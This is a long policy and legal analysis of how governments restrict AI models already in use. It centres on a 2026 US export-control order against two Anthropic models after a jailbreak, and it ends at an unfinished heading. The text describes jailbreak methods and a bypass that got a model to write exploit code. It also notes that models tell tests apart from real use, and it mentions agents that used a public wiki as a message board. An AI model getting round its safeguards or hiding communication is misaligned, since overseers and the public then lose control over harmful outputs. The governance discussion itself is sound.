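# When governments restrict AI models already in use: standards of evidence, proportionality and transparency

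## What governments can do about an AI model already in use

A deployed AI model is one that customers or the public can already use. In 2026 several governments acted against such models. In January Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In June the US government placed export controls (rules that require a company to get a licence before supplying a technology to foreigners) on two new models from the American developer Anthropic. The company then switched both off for all its customers, as The Korea Times reported in *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). Governments can also take much milder measures, starting with a letter of questions. The effect of any measure depends a good deal on how the model reaches its users.

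### How a model reaches its users

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of connected simple calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training a model means adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

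*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options for releasing a model on a scale. At one end, a company keeps its model entirely to itself. Further along, people use the model through a website or app, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests and get answers back. In all these cases, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. At the far end are open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

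A company that serves a model over the internet can quickly stop serving it. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. A company can also make a less drastic change, such as adding a filter, and every user then gets the repaired version whether they want it or not.

None of these measures work for a downloaded model. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep running it or post it elsewhere. The developer also can't make people install a corrected version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are released. A government order to recall an open-weight model would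 therefore close the official download page but leave existing copies running, many of them abroad.

Even when a model runs on its provider's servers, it stays under control only while its weights remain secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

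### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Staff can also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse. Developers usually combine several safeguards because each one fails to catch some misuse.

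A developer can turn one model into two products by giving each different safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the models in the June case, share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 with strong safeguards to the general public, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

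A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People have jailbroken models by writing requests in Morse code or by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues describe an initiative in which volunteers contributed more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They found that the success rate of such attacks had been falling but remained relatively high. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks.

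If every model on the market can be jailbroken, the existence of a jailbreak can't be enough reason to withdraw one, because the same reason would apply to all of them. What the jailbreak unlocks matters much more. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and some jailbreaks only get into this margin. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor group, which is the reading that suits the company. But the distinction is real, and an official who hears that "the safeguards failed" needs to ask which part of them failed.

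### The measures, from mild to severe

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien and colleagues, is an early framework for what developers can do when a model in use turns out to be dangerous. Their options include limiting who can use the model, how often, which features they can use and for what purposes, and, as a last resort, shutting it down. A government mostly acts by getting a company to take one of these steps, though it can try some gentler measures first.

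The gentlest measure is a request for information. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, as The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Users don't notice such requests, but a company can be fined for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The maximum fine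 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Officials can also ask a company to change something without a legal order. US officials tried this before the June order but failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials can make the same kind of request about a model already in use. Informal requests are quick, but they leave outsiders little to examine, and a company may agree mainly because it fears what officials would do if it refused.

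Governments can go a step further and order a company to fix a problem by a deadline, which lets the model stay in service while the company repairs it. On 2 January 2026 India's IT ministry wrote to X, the social network that carries Grok, after users had prompted the chatbot to make sexualised images of people. According to Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy*, X had to stop the unlawful material at once, audit Grok's safeguards, penalise users who broke the rules and report on all this within 72 hours.

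A government or a court can also restrict only some of a model's functions. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court barred xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people without their permission, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for violations, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026). Restrictions can also limit who may use a model. In late June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations before anyone else.

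Such limits can be much wider in practice than their wording suggests. The Dutch ban protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. As a result, xAI is no longer allowed to offer the function anywhere in the world, according to Offlimits (2026), the organisation that won the case. In June, the US order barred only foreign nationals from the two models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The severity of a limit therefore depends partly on whether the company can distinguish the affected users or uses from the others.

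Limits on functions also have a technical weakness. *Deployment Corrections* lists further training as a way to remove dangerous capabilities, but cautions that one of the main training methods steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. A jailbreak may therefore bring those outputs back.

Suspension makes the whole model unavailable for a time. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). About three weeks later, after X had given a written commitment, an Indonesian official announced that access would return "conditionally" (RTHK, 2026, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*). A national block leaves the service running in other countries, whereas an order to the developer can end it everywhere.

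Permanent withdrawal is the most severe measure. Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may request a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal and recall, for which only the general words "where necessary and appropriate" apply. A Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recall on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not done so before in connection with specific incidents.

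Legislators can also permanently ban a whole type of AI system. Since 2 December 2026, the date announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. American states have moved away from shutdown requirements. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a "kill switch" provision, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds nothing like it in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

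### How this differs from refusing a release

People start to rely on a model once it is in use, so restricting it then disrupts them more than stopping it before release would. Companies have built products on it, and their customers would lose those too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers also need a model to stay the same so that others can reproduce their results. After the June order, Cornelißen advised software developers to write their programs so that they could switch to another model by changing settings instead of rebuilding the program. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so presumably few people had built much on it. An order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

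The harm may also have started already. When Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot was producing explicit images of women and children, and every day of deliberation would have meant more victims. This is a good reason to act fast, but it supports a permanent restriction less strongly, since a temporary one stops the harm just as quickly and leaves time to investigate.

Before release, a government's only evidence is tests and forecasts, which miss some risks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that later improvements, integrations and uses can create risks that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that companies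 have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so any check before release is likely to be rushed. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company.

Once a model is released, there are records of what it did. Cornelißen recounts, for example, that in September 2026 the Commission confirmed it had an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It therefore seems fair to expect better evidence for withdrawing a model than for delaying a model's release. But the company holds most of these records, and Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. This makes requests for information more important than they may seem.

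### Five questions for any order

Governments have no settled procedure for choosing among these measures. After the June order Axios observed that the United States had shown it could stop a leading model, but had no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger a decision or how the public would know that it was justified. Anthropic likewise complains that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action. Five questions cover most of what is missing:

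- Is the order lawful? Some law must give the government this power, and it is not obvious that a law written for another purpose, such as controlling exports, stretches to an AI service that the public already uses.
- Does evidence support it? Somebody has to show that the model really does what officials fear, ideally with tests that others can repeat.
- Does it reduce risk, given what other models can do? If a weaker model still on the market gives the same help, withdrawing the stronger one may protect nobody. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with other available tools.
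- Is it proportionate? The measure should serve a legitimate aim, work, restrict no more than needed and cost less than it gains.
- Can people see it and challenge it? The company and its users need to know the reasons, and they need someone independent to appeal to, even where part of the evidence has to stay secret.

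## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Officials and Anthropic agree on the main dates but disagree about what they told each other on Friday 12 June and how dangerous the flaw behind the order was. Much of the public record of that day comes from reporters' anonymous sources, so it matters who is making each claim.

### The run-up and the launch

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them into working attacks. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace how this programme, Project Glasswing, grew from 12 American firms to well over a hundred organisations, many of them abroad. They cite a Washington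 Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one newcomer, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Other outlets named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when officials asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode.

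Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 2 June the administration published an executive order that asked developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. The scheme was voluntary and gave officials no way to stop a release, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* points out. Officials nevertheless made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new order, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

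On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, so only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public. Fable 5 passed certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

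### Amazon's warning

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of these safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. By Anthropic's account, the technique got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

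Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say this happened almost by accident, after Jassy mentioned the flaw on a White House call about something else. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Jassy reportedly also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

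### Friday 12 June

Senior officials met at the White House that morning. The administration had also asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, to help review the flaw. The NSA replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Officials told Politico that he asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model.

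Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick relied on export control law and warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He said he was acting because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details of the concern.

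The models stayed online for more than four and a half hours after that. Software developer Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it got its first error at 9:59 pm (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison 2026). The 90-minute deadline therefore seems to have come from the phone call, not the letter. If it ran from 1 pm, it expired at 2:30, and the government waited almost three more hours before acting.

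On paper, US citizens and permanent residents could have kept using both models. But US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would also have had to identify every foreign student and visa holder among its users in the United States, which it could not reliably do.

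The bar also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Checking nationality would have been easier for Mythos 5, which had a short list of known customers, but those organisations employ foreigners too.

### Two and a half weeks offline

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and on Monday 15 June they met government researchers at the Commerce Department, including some from its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The talks ended with the controls still in place. One person briefed on the talks told WIRED that Fable 5's return would probably depend on Anthropic fully resolving the jailbreak concerns. That was a demanding condition, since many specialists doubt that anyone can make a model immune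 to jailbreaks.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could name everyone who would get it. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 27 June the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved Fable 5's return, although other agencies had, according to *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (Axios, 2026).

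On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It had been offline for more than 18 days, about six times as long as it had been public beforehand.

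Anthropic published four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
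- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and promised to monitor around the clock the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

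It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says the controls were lifted in exchange for security commitments. Anthropic describes its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had already been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The published commitments contain no penalty for breaking them, though the June order had already shown the company that the government could restrict its models.

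### The government's account

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and former White House "AI czar", gave the fullest public account in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full cyber abilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable could hardly be minor, and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". By his account, the administration imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

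Sacks's account was secondhand. He begins the post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), by explaining that it sets out what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. But officials told reporters much the same. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". This official said colleagues were baffled that Amodei, who had compared the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, would not take it offline to deal with a known security flaw.

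The case for the order is serious. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class abilities were too dangerous for the public, so any flaw in Fable 5's safeguards looked alarming. The company that warned of one had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet. The NSA appeared to confirm the flaw. Officials say they first asked for a voluntary pause of a product that was three days old, which would have done far less harm than a major cyberattack. If they had good grounds to think that bypassing the safeguards gave access to Mythos's full abilities, it was reasonable to ask for the pause, and to consider an order when Anthropic would not agree.

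It is much less clear whether they had such grounds. WIRED and Politico both report the NSA's view through anonymous sources, and neither describes the tests behind it or mentions a classified report. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* relays an Economist report in which Senator Mark Warner recounts a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Rudd reportedly told Warner that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This would explain why officials were frightened of Mythos, but it is not evidence that Fable 5's users could access the same abilities.

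The government has said little on the record. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached this view only after the order, so the two statements can both be true. It is still unclear what evaluation the officials had on 12 June.

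The Amazon report may also not have been the only motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous source who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion would fit Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does. He wrote about foreign military intelligence, and the jailbreak of Fable 5 does not by itself explain why he also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to break and only a small group of users.

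### Anthropic's account

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its view, Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed simple flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic only "verbal evidence". The company objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" on this basis, and warned that the same standard, if applied to all leading developers, would essentially halt their new releases.

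Some outsiders agreed, including Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Unlike most commentators, Moussouris had read the report, but Anthropic had shared it with her.

Others suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which Sacks denied. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by posting that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. His post shows that he was pleased, but not that the dispute influenced Lutnick's decision.

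The two sides also give different versions of several events:

| Question | Officials' version | Anthropic's version | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government approve the launch? | One official says only that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government gave explicit approval | An unnamed official and Anthropic, both in Axios |
| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes | Unnamed officials; an Anthropic spokesperson on the retreat and an unnamed person on the timing, in Politico |
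| Did officials ask for cooperation first? | They begged for hours | They only declared a 90-minute deadline | Unnamed people on both sides, in Politico |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw? | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything | Sacks by name; an unnamed source in Fox Business |

Some of these accounts conflict less than they seem to. The hours of "begging" could be the time between the 1 pm call and the letter. Amodei could have declined to take the model down that afternoon but been willing to work on a repair, which only one side would call a refusal. The supposed approval is also ambiguous. Another source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government "did not object", and since the June executive order gave officials no power to block a release, the approval may have been no more than the lack of an objection. The Washington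 Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before the launch, so different agencies may well have told Anthropic different things.

### What each side wants from such decisions

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to stop a dangerous model. Rozenshtein recounts that two days before the letter, Amodei published an essay calling for such a power, based on third-party assessment and with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its statement on the order, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

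Security specialists made similar demands in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross on Sunday 14 June. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised it. More than 80 people had signed by the time Reuters reported on it, and nearly 150 by the time of Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) on 16 June. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders. SC Media lists four conditions that they set for any regulation of AI:

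- It should rest on scientific evidence.
- It should come out of a democratic process.
- Enforcement should be fair and transparent.
- The government should use restrictions only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety.

Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought the letter's claims contradicted each other, and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway because Glasswing is exclusive. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. These criticisms do not affect the four conditions, which could be right even if the order against Fable 5 was justified.

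The administration wanted to keep more discretion. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government, and that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they were below that level. Kessler told the House committee that more rules on releases were likely, but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Kessler added that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June executive order. That route is voluntary, but the prospect of the bureau using those tools puts considerable pressure on developers to follow it. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

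### Allied governments

The letter made no exception for allies. The British prime minister's office asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). NATO lost its access to Mythos. Days earlier, Anthropic had been negotiating access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Helen Toner told the Financial Times that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allies were supposed to be using the model for their own cyber defence at the time.

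The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*), but acknowledged that the new models raise serious security concerns. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). At the G7 summit that week, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models (DW).

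After the order, leading French politicians urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, the French AI developer. Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate, wrote that a nation which depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the order, that requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system American forces depend on.

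## Whether the law gives the government the power

The law behind an order against a model determines what officials have to show, to whom, and which court, if any, can check their work. These requirements vary a lot. Under one of the procurement laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic in March, the Defense Secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to committees of Congress before excluding a supplier, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter gave Anthropic no reason beyond a general reference to foreign military intelligence. Officials who can choose which law to use therefore have some control over how much they must prove.

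The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts legality among the core tenets of the rule of law, meaning that officials may act only where they have clear authority. American courts apply a related principle, the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it takes control of a matter of great economic or political importance. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) thought this doctrine would require new legislation before an agency could license AI models. They were considering a permanent licensing system, and a temporary control on two models is a smaller use of power. But Congress passed the export statute in 2018, before anything like Fable 5 existed, so whether the government has the power depends a good deal on how broadly the statute's terms can be read.

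### The letter and its two legal bases

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. Most controls are public, and exporters check a published list of items and restricted buyers to see whether they need a licence. BIS can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation.

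BIS had sent such letters before, but for narrower purposes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters that required American firms to get a licence before supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to specific buyers, mostly in China, that had possible links to weapons of mass destruction. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. The June letter applied to every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

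Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, applies to exports that could serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd choice, because the order also covered citizens of every other country and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

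Commerce can answer this by pointing to the risk of diversion, where a product goes to an innocent buyer and then on to a forbidden one. BIS has described "is informed" letters as one way to warn companies about that risk. AI accounts are easy to divert, since a foreign agency can borrow a login or rent a server in a friendly country. Axios reported that Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he partly lifted the controls on 26 June. The risk could plausibly justify extending a rule about a few countries to anonymous accounts elsewhere. It is a poor justification for covering Anthropic's own foreign engineers or an allied government's testers, because Anthropic knew who they were.

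The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), fits the breadth of the order better. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the government can impose them by informing a person that a licence is required. These controls apply to a technology rather than a type of buyer, so a worldwide licence requirement is less surprising. But they are meant for technologies that several agencies have jointly identified. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic's models had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global reports. Kessler may be right if the agencies had already identified this kind of AI, but otherwise the government skipped a step that the statute seems to require.

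### Whether a prompt and its answer are an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, so the order's legality also depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. Under the regulations, a company exports an item when it sends it out of the country. It makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. Lutnick relied on both definitions. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter covered "sending or taking" the models abroad as well as "release of the model" to foreign nationals.

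Rozenshtein considers the model weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself and a foreign engineer who can open the file has probably received a "release" of it. But Anthropic's customers never get the weights, so controlling only the weights would affect some of its foreign staff and almost none of its users.

For ordinary users, the government has to argue that access to the running model is a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having only "potential access" to technology, because the technology has not been revealed. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". If it is not a release, Commerce had no power under the deemed-export rule to cut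 off foreign users who live in the United States.

The treatment of cloud computing supports the same conclusion. BIS classified it as a service outside the regulations, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software on American servers. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some remote access under export control. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that controls on providing access to models create uncertainty for the whole cloud-computing industry. If letting a foreigner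 use a program on an American server is an export, there is no obvious reason to limit the rule to AI.

The government's best argument for treating access as a release is probably distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, which transfers some of the original's abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models, so it would find it awkward to argue in court that access transfers none of a model's abilities.

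Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but this is laborious, and the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone could distill a model through a chat window should not make access to that window a release. The case for chat access may be even stronger, because someone with object code has the entire program, while a Fable 5 user has only some of the model's answers.

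The analogy doesn't fully answer the concern about distillation. If foreign laboratories are already extracting abilities this way, their access is more than "theoretical or potential". But distillation takes an enormous number of queries, so it is a much stronger reason to restrict bulk use or certain customers than to stop an Indian citizen studying in Ohio from asking Fable 5 for help with an essay.

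Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, which avoids the problem of release. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes the missing piece of such an attack tool for a foreign user, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly released it to that user. This seems to be the government's most promising theory, because it covers the kind of output that worried officials.

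This theory does not easily justify the order that Lutnick issued. He required a licence for the two models rather than for particular outputs, and did not say which controlled items those outputs would help anyone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most "potential access". Almost all of what Fable 5 produces has nothing to do with cyberattacks. To ban all foreign access on this theory, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein accepts that this argument could work in principle, but it turns the legal question into a factual one about the jailbreak, on which the two sides disagreed.

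Anthropic could also plausibly rely on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely, according to Harvard Law Review. Anthropic never distributed Fable 5's code or weights, but the government can hardly use that to argue that the exception does not apply. Either access to Fable 5 does not give users the model, in which case there was no release to control, or it does, in which case Anthropic had already released the model to the general public on 9 June. This argument would not help with Mythos 5, which went to a small group of partners.

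Other legal bases would also have had problems. BIS could have put the models on its public control list, but the entry for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it was rescinding. The Treasury can restrict cloud services under the economic sanctions law, as it has done with Russia, but that law protects "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. Rozenshtein calls the export theory "facially plausible", while Harvard Law Review calls it "novel and uncertain". These judgements are compatible, because the government had an arguable case on weights and on outputs that help with attacks, but a poor one on everything else that people use a chatbot for.

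### What a court could review

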